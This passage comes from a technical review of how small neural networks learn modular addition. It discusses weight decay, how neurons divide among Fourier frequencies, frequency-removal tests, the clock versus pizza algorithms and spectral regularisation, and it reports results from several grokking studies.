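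The competition doesn't need weight decay either. When He et al. trained on the whole table without it, each neuron still ended up with a single frequency. Weight decay becomes important when part of the table is missing. Waves of different frequencies are then no longer exactly orthogonal over the training pairs, so the gradient for one frequency also contributes to others.

When the model trained on 75% of the table, this interference produced the perturbed Fourier solution described earlier, which was in place by about step 2,200. Weight decay removes the extra frequencies because it shrinks every frequency by the same fraction per step, while the gradient of the loss keeps rebuilding the leading frequency and barely strengthens the others.

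If data is scarce enough, the mechanism does not form without weight decay. When Nanda and colleagues trained their transformer without weight decay, removing the key frequencies never became more harmful, which suggests that the network had not begun to use them.

Wang and colleagues describe weight decay as setting a survival threshold that already applies during the competition. Without weight decay, each frequency in their simplified equations grows to infinity in a finite time, which is shorter for a frequency that starts large and well aligned. With weight decay, the equations behave as if time slowed down and never passed a limit proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. A frequency that would need longer than this limit to reach infinity decays towards zero instead. Doubling λ halves the limit, so fewer frequencies survive. In a real network, growth stops once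 the weights leave the range where the approximation holds.

Their experiments show both sides of the threshold. They trained networks with 2,000 neurons on 80% of the table for modulus 113 and gave a tenth of the training pairs random labels.

| Weight decay λ | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Learned all training labels, including the random ones, but got almost no test pairs right |
| 0.0001 | Learned nearly all training labels and generalised |
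| 0.0005 | Generalised and ignored the random labels |
| 0.001 | Failed to learn |

During training, the weights of most neurons shrank towards zero. The few neurons that grew had nearly all of their energy at one frequency, and correctly labelled pairs drove most of their growth. A population can therefore become sharply tuned both because surviving neurons sharpen and because untuned neurons shrink. An unweighted average of sharpness over all neurons would mix these two effects, since a neuron with almost no weight left can have any spectrum.

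### Networks that learn without the delay

If grokking itself produced single-frequency neurons, networks that generalise steadily should lack them. Manning-Coe and colleagues tested this by changing only the scale of the starting weights. Their networks had 512 neurons and no attention, and they learned addition modulo 113 from 70% of the table. They counted a run as grokking if the network took more than twice as long to generalise as to fit the training set. The networks grokked when the starting weights were multiplied by more than about 0.4, and learned steadily when the multiplier was smaller.

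Neurons settled mainly on one frequency in networks with and without grokking, with similar mean IPRs (0.43 and 0.53 respectively), so the delay in generalising had no clear effect on neuron tuning. This result fits the theory of competition, which assumes small starting weights. In this experiment, networks with small starting weights learned without a delay, so the proof explains why neurons become sharp but does not by itself explain why some networks take so long to generalise.

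Transformers show the same pattern when the amount of training data varies instead. The networks of Nanda and colleagues grokked when trained on 30 to 50% of the table, but generalised at once when trained on 60% or more. All the networks that generalised used a version of the same Fourier algorithm. The Gini coefficient of the neuron-logit map was 0.79 and 0.77 for training on 40% and 50% of the table, and between 0.80 and 0.91 for the four networks trained on 60 to 90%. The networks that generalised at once were at least as concentrated as those that grokked, although only one network was reported for each amount of data.

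A sharply tuned neuron therefore indicates which solution a network has found, but gives little information about whether the network memorised first. A researcher cannot reconstruct the training curve from neuron tuning in the final weights.

Steady learning does not always produce sharp neurons, however. In some of Manning-Coe and colleagues' networks with small starting weights, the neurons were less concentrated on single frequencies, and the networks kept their accuracy better when the team deleted the smallest weights. The effect disappeared when each training step used 200 examples instead of 64, and the two kinds of network then had no significant difference in IPR. The effect therefore depends on the training settings.

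With ten times the weight decay, the effect was much stronger. The mean IPR fell by almost a factor of ten, and deleting 95% of the weights reduced accuracy by 5%. A further 30% increase in weight decay stopped the networks from learning at all.

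## How neurons are divided among frequencies

The neuron-frequency distribution is the number of neurons in the whole network tuned to each frequency. Even if every neuron is tuned to just one frequency, the network may use only a few frequencies or nearly all of them.

### Building the count

Nanda and colleagues sorted their 433 well-fitted neurons by best-fitting frequency. Frequency 14 has 44 neurons, and the other 389 are divided among frequencies 35, 41, 42 and 52, an average of about 97 each. The researchers tried only these five key frequencies in the fits, so the counts can't show that the network ignores the other 51. The evidence for that comes from the neuron-logit map, where no other frequency had a sizeable norm.

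A count also treats every neuron as equally important. At each key frequency, the output weights read a wave in a + b from the neurons, with an amplitude of about 44 at frequency 14, and 42, 45, 67 and 64 at the other four. Frequency 14 had a tenth of the counted neurons but supplied about a sixth of the total amplitude. Counts are even less reliable in networks like those of Wang and colleagues, where most neurons shrink towards zero, because a neuron with almost no weight still counts as one. Weighting each neuron by its energy avoids this.

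The four retrained networks had these key frequencies:

- 2, 9, 19 and 31
- 40, 44 and 53
- 31, 45, 49 and 52
- 17, 32, 42 and 51

Across all five networks, only frequencies 31, 42 and 52 appear twice. If each network drew its frequencies at random from the 56 available, we would expect about 2.8 overlaps, so we see no sign that the networks tend to learn the same frequencies.

Neurons in an untrained network can also be grouped by frequency, since every random neuron has a strongest one. With 512 neurons and 56 frequencies, each frequency would get about 9 neurons, give or take 3. An even spread is therefore evidence of learned structure only if the neurons are also sharply tuned.

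### Sharp neurons with a flat average

How sharp the neurons are does not determine how many frequencies the network uses. Suppose the modulus is 23, which gives 11 frequencies, and each neuron has exactly one frequency, with the neurons spread evenly among them. If we count the cosine and sine of a frequency together, each neuron has an IPR of 1, the highest possible. The average of the neurons' energy spectra has 11 equal entries, so its IPR is 1/11, the lowest possible.

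The table compares this network with three others, all with neurons of equal energy.

| How the neurons use the 11 frequencies | Mean IPR of the neurons | IPR of the averaged spectrum | Gini of the averaged spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each, spread over all 11 | 1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| One each, spread over the same 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Every neuron mixes the same 4 equally | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
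| Every neuron mixes all 11 equally | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

The top and bottom rows have the same averaged spectrum, although one network has perfectly tuned neurons and the other has none. The two middle rows also share an averaged spectrum. When neurons have equal energy, the IPR of the averaged spectrum is at most the mean IPR of the individual neurons. A wide gap between these two values means that sharply tuned neurons are spread over many frequencies.

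The Gini coefficients that Nanda and colleagues tracked are averaged measures, since the team pooled all the neurons for the neuron-logit map and the embedding matrix contains no neurons. A rising Gini coefficient in either matrix shows that the network is concentrating on fewer frequencies, but each neuron could still mix several of them.

The Gini coefficient is also not a reliable measure of how many frequencies a transformer uses. The transformer trained on 80% of the table had two key frequencies and an embedding Gini of 0.62, while the one trained on 50% had five and a Gini of 0.75. Two clean peaks would have given a Gini of 0.96, but a faint background at other frequencies lowers the coefficient, as in the earlier example.

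### Why a network might use every frequency

He and colleagues, whose network covered all 11 frequencies, explain why this diversity helps by starting with a single neuron. If a neuron follows frequency k with phase φ and squares its input, its contribution to the score of answer j is proportional to

cos²(w(x − y)/2) × [cos(w(x + y − j)) + 2cos(wj + 2φ) + cos(w(x + y + j) + 4φ)].

The first cosine in the brackets peaks at the right answer. The other two are noise, but they depend on the phase, so they cancel when many neurons with evenly spread phases share a frequency.

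The factor in front of the brackets doesn't depend on the phase, so spreading the phases cannot remove it. At each frequency, the factor is close to zero for some pairs of numbers, and neurons at that frequency contribute almost nothing to the right answer for those pairs. At frequency 1, two numbers that are 11 apart have a factor of only 0.005, but at frequency 2 the same pair has a factor of 0.98. A network with several frequencies can therefore cover pairs for which any one frequency has a small factor.

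When every frequency has the same number of neurons and their phases are evenly spread, the sum has a simple form. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the right answer, 8, scores 10.5 in suitable units. The answers 6 and 10, which are twice each input, score 4.75, and the other 20 answers score −1. He et al. call this a flawed indicator function because a perfect one would have a single peak, but the right answer still leads by a wide margin.

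To test whether this diversity helps, they built networks of 128 equally strong neurons by hand and limited how many frequencies the neurons could use. They averaged the loss over every possible choice of frequencies.

| Frequencies used | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All 11 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Guessing would give a loss of 3.14. Phases also matter, since the loss was 4.82 when all 11 frequencies were present but the phases were confined to a fifth of the circle. Because the neurons had a fixed strength, the experiment measures how efficiently a network uses its weights. A trained network could also scale up its weights.

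Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, reached a similar conclusion without following the course of training. They looked for the weights of a fixed total size that have the largest margin, which is the smallest gap, over all input pairs, between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score. The best solution under a penalty on the weights approaches this largest margin as the penalty becomes very weak. For networks with one hidden layer, a square activation function and at least 4(P − 1) neurons, they proved that every largest-margin solution has single-frequency neurons and uses every frequency.

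At that optimum, the score is a spike, high at the right answer and equal at all the wrong ones. A spike has a flat spectrum, so building one requires every frequency. The network of He and colleagues has extra peaks because it applies the same input weights to both numbers. With separate weights for each number, as in the theorem, the phases can cancel those peaks too.

When Morwani and colleagues trained networks with 500 neurons on addition modulo 71, the neurons spread almost evenly over the frequencies. This happened both with the square activation and the penalty used in the proof, and with ReLU and an ordinary penalty on the sum of squared weights, a setup the theorem does not cover. A typical neuron had about 90% of its input weights' energy at its strongest frequency in the ReLU network, and almost 100% in the network with the square activation.

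*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how training reaches the best solution in networks with the square activation that train on the whole table, while the length of each neuron's weight lists stays fixed. It proves that, from a suitable random start, each neuron is equally likely to end up at any frequency. The even spread then follows from many neurons each settling on a frequency by chance, without coordination.

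The 2023 transformer clearly did not work this way. If each of its 433 tuned neurons had been assigned one of the 56 frequencies at random, there would have been a 98% chance that every frequency had at least one neuron, but the neurons used only five frequencies. The network's 512 neurons also exceeded the 448 that the theorem of Morwani and colleagues requires at that modulus, but the theorem does not cover attention, strong weight decay or training on part of the table.

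### What decides between few and many

Weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights, is one likely cause, and its effect depends on the activation function. In a network with one hidden layer and ReLU, doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies its output by four. Two neurons with half the squared weight each therefore produce the same total output as one, so weight decay does not favour either arrangement. With the square activation, doubling the weights multiplies the output by eight, and the two smaller neurons together produce only 71% as much as the single neuron, so weight decay favours concentrating the output in fewer neurons. Morwani and colleagues penalised the cube of each neuron's norm in their proof, which removes this advantage.

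The same calculation may explain why transformers drop frequencies. A wave has to pass through the embedding, the attention layer, the neurons and the output weights, and weight decay penalises each of these. Dividing the signal among more frequencies makes it weaker at every stage, so the network needs more weight to produce the same output. The theorem does not prove this, but the explanation is consistent with the survival threshold of Wang and colleagues, in which stronger weight decay leaves fewer surviving frequencies.

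*Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026) compares two kinds of regularisation in a network with 512 neurons and 48 frequencies. A norm penalty produced groups of about 10 neurons at every frequency, close to the 10.7 that an even split would give. Strong weight decay instead concentrated the neurons on a few low frequencies. Multiplying every number by a constant turns one frequency into another, so nothing in modular addition favours low frequencies, and the preference for them may be specific to the training setup.

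Dropout also leads to more frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, six transformers that generalised had five to nine key frequencies. Their embedding Gini coefficients were only 0.19 to 0.26, although the three with the higher dropout rate got more than 99.95% of test answers right. Nanda and colleagues suggest that dropout requires redundancy because any neuron may be switched off, and that the networks may also have needed longer training.

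In contrast, changing the data, modulus or depth made little difference to the number of frequencies. All 26 of the generalising transformers that they trained with weight decay had between two and five key frequencies:

| Transformers trained with weight decay | Networks | Key frequencies per network |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus 113, 30% of the table | 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Modulus 113, 40 to 90% of the table | 6 | 2 to 5 |
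| Modulus 113, two layers | 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Modulus 53 | 5 | 3 to 4 |
| Modulus 109 | 5 | 4 to 5 |

The number of key frequencies shows no clear trend with the share of the table used for training. Networks trained on 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the table had four, five, four, three, two and four key frequencies, with only one network at each share. Networks trained on the whole table, such as those of He and colleagues, covered every frequency, but they also lacked attention and strong weight decay, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

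*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) studied networks without attention trained on arithmetic with some wrong labels, and kept only each neuron's dominant frequency. Every frequency had at least one neuron once the network had 513 neurons or more, and total strength became more even across frequencies as the networks grew wider. Assigning neurons to frequencies at random would also produce both patterns as width increases.

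### Transformers and fully connected networks

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* provides the most direct comparison of architectures. It trained a transformer and two fully connected networks, which lack attention, on 20% of the addition table for modulus 97. The top-5 shares given earlier come from this experiment.

| Network | Five strongest frequencies | Their share of embedding energy |
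|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0, 16, 29, 32, 34 | 98.5% |
| Fully connected, GELU | 6, 12, 21, 37, 46 | 74.7% |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 6, 7, 11, 16, 21 | 75.6% |

If energy were spread equally across frequencies, any five would hold about 10% of it, so all three embeddings are concentrated. The transformer's five hold a much larger share than those of the other two networks, and the study suggests that attention promotes sparsity. The transformer's five include frequency 0, the constant term, so four waves and a constant account for nearly all of its energy. The other two networks have at least five waves and a good deal of energy at other frequencies.

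The shared embedding cannot explain the difference, because the fully connected networks also had one, but the training settings might. The transformer used the AdamW optimiser with a weight decay of 5, while the fully connected networks used stochastic gradient descent with much weaker decay. The study found that such settings had exaggerated an earlier difference in how long the two architectures took to grok. It reports the spectra of only one network of each type, so the 98.5% could reflect attention, regularisation or the particular run.

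### A short list is one form of the structured solution

Wang and colleagues prove that a ReLU network can add correctly whether its neurons all share one frequency, cover every frequency, or are divided in any other way, provided that the phases are random, each neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases, and the network is wide enough. Trained networks can also differ in how many frequencies they depend on. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained the standard way needed an average of 6.7 frequencies to recover 95% of the accuracy, while networks trained with a different learning rule needed 9.3.

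A network can answer correctly without using waves. Morwani and colleagues construct one by writing the whole table of answers into its weights, with two neurons for each pair of inputs, or 25,538 neurons for modulus 113. Each neuron's weight lists contain a single spike, so all of their spectra are flat. The network's averaged spectrum would be as flat as that of a network whose sharply tuned neurons cover all 56 frequencies evenly. The two networks differ in the spectra of their individual neurons, so a flat average is a reason to examine the neurons one by one before concluding that a network has only memorised.

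## Testing whether the dominant frequencies do the work

A concentrated spectrum means that a few waves are large in a network's weights or activations, but the answers may not depend on those waves, because later layers may not use a large wave and may rely on a small one. To test this, researchers delete some frequencies from a trained network and measure how the answers change.

### Restricted and excluded loss

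Nanda and colleagues turned this test into two measures, both based on the network's loss. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, averaged over input pairs. It is close to 0 when the network assigns the right answer a probability near 1. If the network assigns all 113 answers the same probability, the loss is ln 113, or about 4.73.

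They compute restricted loss in four steps:

1. Run the network on all 12,769 pairs and record the logits, which form a 113 × 113 table for each possible answer.
2. Use a two-dimensional Fourier transform to write each table as a sum of products of a wave in a and a wave in b.
3. Keep the constant term and, for each key frequency, the four products cos(wa)cos(wb), sin(wa)sin(wb), sin(wa)cos(wb) and cos(wa)sin(wb). Set everything else to zero.
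4. Rebuild the logits and calculate the loss.

Expanding cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) gives these four products, so with five key frequencies, 20 products remain. Excluded loss reverses step 3 by removing the key frequencies and keeping everything else. Nanda and colleagues measure it on the training pairs, the only ones a network can have memorised. If the network still relies on memorisation, its excluded loss should stay low, because a memorising solution is spread over many frequencies and loses little when a few are removed.

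In the finished 2023 network, keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸. This test kept 40 components, probably the 20 products and the 20 single waves in a or b at the same frequencies. The network did not need the other 12,729 components, which were slightly harmful. Removing them had no practical effect on accuracy, since the probability given to wrong answers fell only from about 24 to 7 parts in 100 million.

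The four retrained networks behaved the same way. Their losses were between 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ with only the key frequencies and between 6.5 and 11 without them. When Nanda and colleagues removed one frequency at a time from the logits of the main network, the loss rose significantly for each of the five key frequencies and did not rise for any of the other 51.

They also intervened earlier in the network, on the activations of its neurons:

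| What remains in the 2023 network | Loss |
|---|---|
| Everything | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Neuron activations along the ten key directions of the neuron-logit map | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Neuron activations along all other directions | 5.27 |
| In each neuron, only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |

The loss of 5.27 is worse than uniform guessing, so what remained favoured wrong answers. However, this result adds little to the evidence from the weights. The ten directions account for all but about 0.55% of the neuron-logit map's norm, so removing them was bound to ruin the model's predictions.

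The last row is better evidence. Waves in a + b can be a small part of a neuron's response, only 11% of the variance in the earlier example. Yet when Nanda and colleagues deleted everything else from the activations, the loss fell by 77%. The network's answers therefore depend on that part of the response and don't need the rest.

*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) also found that a component's size can be a poor guide to its importance. Successful transformers kept more than 99% test accuracy when only the five strongest frequencies in the logits were retained. Yet in some of these networks, no dominant frequency explained more than about 29% of the variance in the neurons' activations, and several explained less than 10%.

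*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) ran both kinds of test on neuron activations in networks that had learned modular addition or subtraction in two artificial languages. It chose the five frequencies with the most activation in the pattern that varies with a + b for addition, or a − b for subtraction. For every random seed, accuracy averaged over the two languages dropped by at least 0.961. The paper did not apply the test to the larger of two numbers, max(a, b), because that answer depends on order and not on a modular sum.

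### Choosing frequencies from the finished network

Restricted and excluded loss have the circularity problem mentioned earlier, because Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies from the finished network. The measures therefore show only in hindsight that the mechanism grows before test accuracy rises.

In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues suggest a way to avoid this problem. At each stage of training, a researcher can compute the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and take the maximum. This requires no knowledge of the final network, and they report that the resulting curves were broadly similar. The method still assumes that the network will use the Fourier basis. It also removes only one frequency at a time, which can hide how much the network depends on several frequencies together.

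Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, found this kind of redundancy in a recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time and updates an internal state. Rangamani trained the network, whose state had 256 values, on 30% of the addition table for modulus 113. The same six frequencies dominated the embedding, the internal states and the output weights. The output matrix had 12 significant directions in six pairs, each dominated by one frequency, so Rangamani could remove frequencies from it one by one.

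| Frequency removed | Accuracy without this frequency alone | Accuracy without this and all frequencies above |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 100% | 100% |
| 29 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 54 | 100% | 87.3% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 28.3% |
| 15 | 100% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.885% |

Removing all six frequencies together lowers accuracy to 0.885%, the rate expected from guessing, although removing any one of them seems to make no difference. Together, the waves at these six frequencies give the right answer a large enough lead that the network can lose one or two. A single wave puts the right answer ahead of its nearest rival by as little as 0.15% of the wave's height, and a little noise can reverse their order. Loss would probably show the damage earlier than accuracy, because it rises as soon as the lead shrinks.

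Rangamani's experiment shows that the output layer relies on these frequencies jointly. It gives less evidence about how the earlier layers compute them, because removing one frequency there also weakened others. The table also covers only one order of removal.

### Random frequencies as a control

Deleting almost anything from a network can harm it, so a fall in accuracy after removing the strongest frequencies is hard to interpret on its own. *Grokking Can Be Steered*, a November 2026 study by Pascal Sager and colleagues, ranked the frequencies by their total energy in the first layer's weights. It then kept or removed the top k and compared the result with 20 random choices of k frequencies per network. The networks had no attention and two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the modulus was 31, which gives 15 frequencies.

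The study did this for networks trained with two learning rules. It defines a learning rule as a method for computing each neuron's learning signal, combined with an optimiser that turns the signals into weight changes. The reference rule was the standard combination of backpropagation and the Adam optimiser. The alternative, credit equalisation, rescaled the gradients of the incoming weights so that every first-layer neuron had a gradient of the same size, without changing its direction. The table shows average test accuracy over five seeds.

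| k | Reference, top k kept | Reference, random k kept | Reference, top k removed | Reference, random k removed | Equalised, top k kept | Equalised, random k kept | Equalised, top k removed | Equalised, random k removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
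| 8 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Removing the top six frequencies from the reference network cuts accuracy to 0.19, while removing six random ones cuts it to 0.62. Much of the damage would therefore occur whichever six were removed, but the extra loss is evidence that the ranking matters. Removing the top k frequencies reduces accuracy more than removing k random ones in every seed, at every k from 2 to 14. The control is demanding because six random frequencies out of 15 include 2.4 of the top six on average.

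Under credit equalisation, the gap between the top six and six random frequencies shrinks from 0.43 to 0.25. These networks still depend most on their leading frequencies, but they spread that dependence over more frequencies. Deep feedback control has a similar effect. During training, a controller pushes the network's output towards the right answer, and each layer learns from the resulting change in its activity. Networks trained this way needed more frequencies than the reference networks to recover 95% of their accuracy.

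For a wider set of rules, the study measured how evenly neurons contribute to the output, using the size of each neuron's output weights. The reference network had the equivalent of about 154 equally strong neurons out of 256, deep feedback control had 235 and credit equalisation had 254. Nero, an optimiser that normalises each neuron's gradient separately, also spread the contribution across almost all the neurons. Seven other optimisers, which normalise in other ways, concentrated it in fewer.

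Weight decay explains the concentration in the reference networks. Their optimiser adds the decay term to the gradient and then rescales the total to a standard size. For a neuron with a weak gradient, most of the resulting step is decay, so its weights shrink. Weakening the decay for these neurons while leaving the gradients unchanged spread out the computation as much as credit equalisation did. Scaling the gradient and decay together left the computation concentrated.

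Credit equalisation also sharpened single neurons, raising the average share of a neuron's input energy at its strongest frequency from 0.667 to 0.884. But the network as a whole came to rely on more frequencies, which a researcher who tracked only neuron sharpness would have missed.

### Clock and pizza

Removal tests can show that a network depends on certain frequencies, but two different computations can use the same frequencies. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. In both networks they studied closely, the embedding placed the numbers around circles, with one circle for each frequency.

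The clock is the rotation algorithm described at the start. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Adding the angles gives 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. Adding angles this way requires multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, which attention can do.

The pizza method averages the two points. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°, and doubling that angle gives 30°, again the position of 1. A network can double the angle without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The method can't distinguish the sums of opposite points, because all such pairs average to the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8 but a different sum. With an odd modulus no two points are exactly opposite, but nearly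 opposite pairs still give a weak signal.

At a single frequency, the two algorithms give these scores to an answer c:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The embedding and the output weights have the same frequencies in both cases, so a Gini coefficient, an IPR or a list of key frequencies cannot distinguish them. The single-frequency fit to each neuron does not help much either. The neuron used earlier to illustrate that fit receives a pizza-style sum, cos(wa) + cos(wb), and still scores at least 96%.

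The scores themselves overlap heavily. *Grokking Can Be Steered* generated artificial logits from each formula and found that the clock waves explained 0.81 of the variance in the pizza logits, and that the pizza waves explained 0.81 of the variance in the clock logits. The algebra gives the same number. Writing the pizza's extra factor as a sum of waves turns the score into

0.64 cos(w(a + b − c)) + 0.21 [cos(w(2a − c)) + cos(w(2b − c))] + smaller terms.

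The first term is the clock formula, and it accounts for 8/π², or 81%, of the variance. Computing restricted loss as defined above would keep only that term. A pizza network restricted to its key frequencies would therefore produce clock scores, so a low restricted loss is compatible with either algorithm.

Two measurements distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm. The first is how well each algorithm's formula fits the logits. In Zhong and colleagues' network with constant attention, which cannot multiply its inputs through attention, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the logits for each of three circles, and the pizza formula explained about 99%. The second is distance irrelevance, the variation in the correct answer's score among input pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its overall variation. It was 0.17 for that network and 0.85 for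 the one with ordinary attention.

By these tests, the networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* did not use the pizza algorithm under any learning rule that generalised. Their distance irrelevance was above 0.97, and adding the pizza waves to the clock waves improved the fit by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial pizza logits. The fitted clock function alone got every held-out pair right, even though the clock waves explained only 0.57 of the variance in the reference network's logits and 0.42 under credit equalisation.

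The 2023 network's output also looks like a clock's. The clock formula explained 95% of the variance in its logits, more than the 81% that a plain pizza allows. A pizza can come closer to the clock formula if it has companion circles at twice its frequencies, as Zhong and colleagues found in their constant-attention network. The companions' contribution has the same form as the 0.21 term above but the opposite sign, so it can cancel that term. But none of the 2023 network's key frequencies is twice another.

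The companion circles also show that a component can be clearly visible in the embedding's spectrum and still add little to accuracy. Alone, they gave only 16.7% accuracy, while the three main circles alone gave 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the network learned the companion circles early in training to handle nearly opposite pairs, and that weight decay later made them mostly redundant.

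Zhong and colleagues found that networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as attention strength increased, and that wider networks switched at higher strengths. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are separate algorithms. They modelled the input to each first-layer neuron as cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′). If the two phases are equal, the neurons at one frequency together receive only the sum of the two points on the circle, as in the pizza algorithm. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons receive both points separately.

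Hundreds of trained networks supported this model. Even in the clock network published by Zhong and colleagues, two directions captured more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs at one frequency, as expected for the pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure clock algorithm does not arise naturally. Networks that receive a and b through separate weights had unrelated phases, and their activity did not depend on a − b. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* also have separate weights, which probably explains their very high distance irrelevance.

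The dispute is not fully settled for the 2023 network, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on 90% of the table with very weak weight decay, whereas Nanda and colleagues used 30% and a weight decay of 1. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both types more abstractly. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and combining several groups leaves one candidate. The spectrum is informative at this level because the frequency sets the spacing, but it does not show how the neurons combine a and b.

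### Changing the spectrum during training

The tests so far alter a finished network. Another approach is to impose a sharp spectrum during training and see whether the network generalises sooner. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) started some transformers with embeddings made of sines and cosines at five frequencies. They trained each one on 30% of the table for modulus 113 and counted how many runs passed 95% test accuracy within 50,000 epochs. Some networks also used "projection", which rescales their internal vectors to length 1, together with normalised output weights and larger logits.

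| Starting embedding | Other settings | Runs that generalised | Mean epochs for those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Weight decay | 2 of 10 | 44,100 |
| Sines and cosines | No weight decay | 0 of 10 | – |
| Sines and cosines | Weight decay | 8 of 10 | 28,550 |
| Random | Projection, no weight decay | 10 of 10 | 1,240 |
| Sines and cosines | Projection, no weight decay | 10 of 10 | 720 |

The sharp starting spectrum helped, but it was neither sufficient for generalisation nor necessary for fast generalisation. A network can start with the right waves and still fail to learn how to combine them. The choice of frequencies mattered little for this modulus, since networks generalised in all 10 runs with each of five random sets of five frequencies, taking 760 to 880 epochs on average. With the same frequencies and modulus 59, none of ten runs generalised, so the benefit may not carry over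 to other tasks.

In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani (2026) instead add a penalty throughout training on the sum of the absolute values of the Fourier coefficients in the embedding and output matrices. This favours a few large frequencies over many small ones, and the networks generalise without the delay and train up to three times faster. The same kind of penalty on the ordinary weights prevented grokking in experiments by Nanda and colleagues, so the effect depends on the basis in which the penalty encourages sparsity.

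This is direct evidence that pushing a spectrum towards few frequencies can speed up learning, but weaker evidence that sharpening causes an ordinary network to generalise. That is because the penalty also shrinks the weights and builds in the Fourier basis, which an ordinary network has to learn.

Dalal and colleagues also trained networks on several operations at once. Addition and subtraction shared one set of frequencies. The spectra of addition and multiplication were mixed in the same embedding dimensions, which makes it harder to remove one operation's frequencies without damaging the other operation. Applying the penalty to groups of dimensions separated these two spectra.

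## When the statistics change relative to test accuracy

To compare when a statistic changes with when test accuracy rises, a researcher has to measure both in the same run. Both times depend on how the researcher defines them. Researchers usually date the rise in accuracy to the first step at which it passes a threshold, which is 90% in some papers and 95% in others. A statistic can start to change, change fastest and settle at points thousands of steps apart, so two papers with similar curves can seem to disagree because they date different points.

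### Three phases in the 2023 run

Nanda and colleagues divided their main run into three phases, followed by a stable period. Each epoch was a single training step.

| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | High | Still high | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
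| Gini coefficient of the spectra | Roughly flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

During memorisation, training loss and excluded loss fell together. Excluded loss leaves out the key frequencies, so the network was fitting the training pairs without them. Over the next 8,000 epochs, training loss stayed low but excluded loss climbed, which shows that the network's correct answers on the training pairs came to depend on the key frequencies. The sum of squared weights fell smoothly over the same period, which suggests that weight decay drove this shift.

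Test loss stayed high during circuit formation because the memorising weights still added errors on unseen pairs. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five key frequencies in the logits of earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the network), accuracy improved. The network could therefore have generalised sooner without its memorising weights. During cleanup, weight decay removed those weights, the sum of squared weights dropped sharply, and test loss fell.

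The Gini coefficient rose sharply only during cleanup, after the circuit had formed. The delay is probably due to the coefficient's sensitivity to a low background, shown earlier in the example with 56 frequencies. If so, the steep part of the curve mainly marks when the memorising weights were removed. An energy share should have risen earlier in the same run, but the team did not measure one.

Restricted loss changed long before test loss did, but researchers can compute it only in hindsight. They can compute the Gini coefficient during training, but in this run it rose sharply just as test loss dropped, so it would have given little warning.

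The four retrained networks went through the same phases in the same order. All five networks finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times in each. The end of memorisation therefore did not determine when a network would generalise.

### Structure at the moment of memorisation

In the 2023 run, the loss measures show no use of the key frequencies before epoch 1,400, but networks without attention can already contain much of the algorithm by the time they have memorised the training data. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* trained 15 networks with 256 ReLU neurons on 30% of the addition table for modulus 97. It saved each network when training accuracy first reached 99%, at which point the networks got none of the held-out pairs right.

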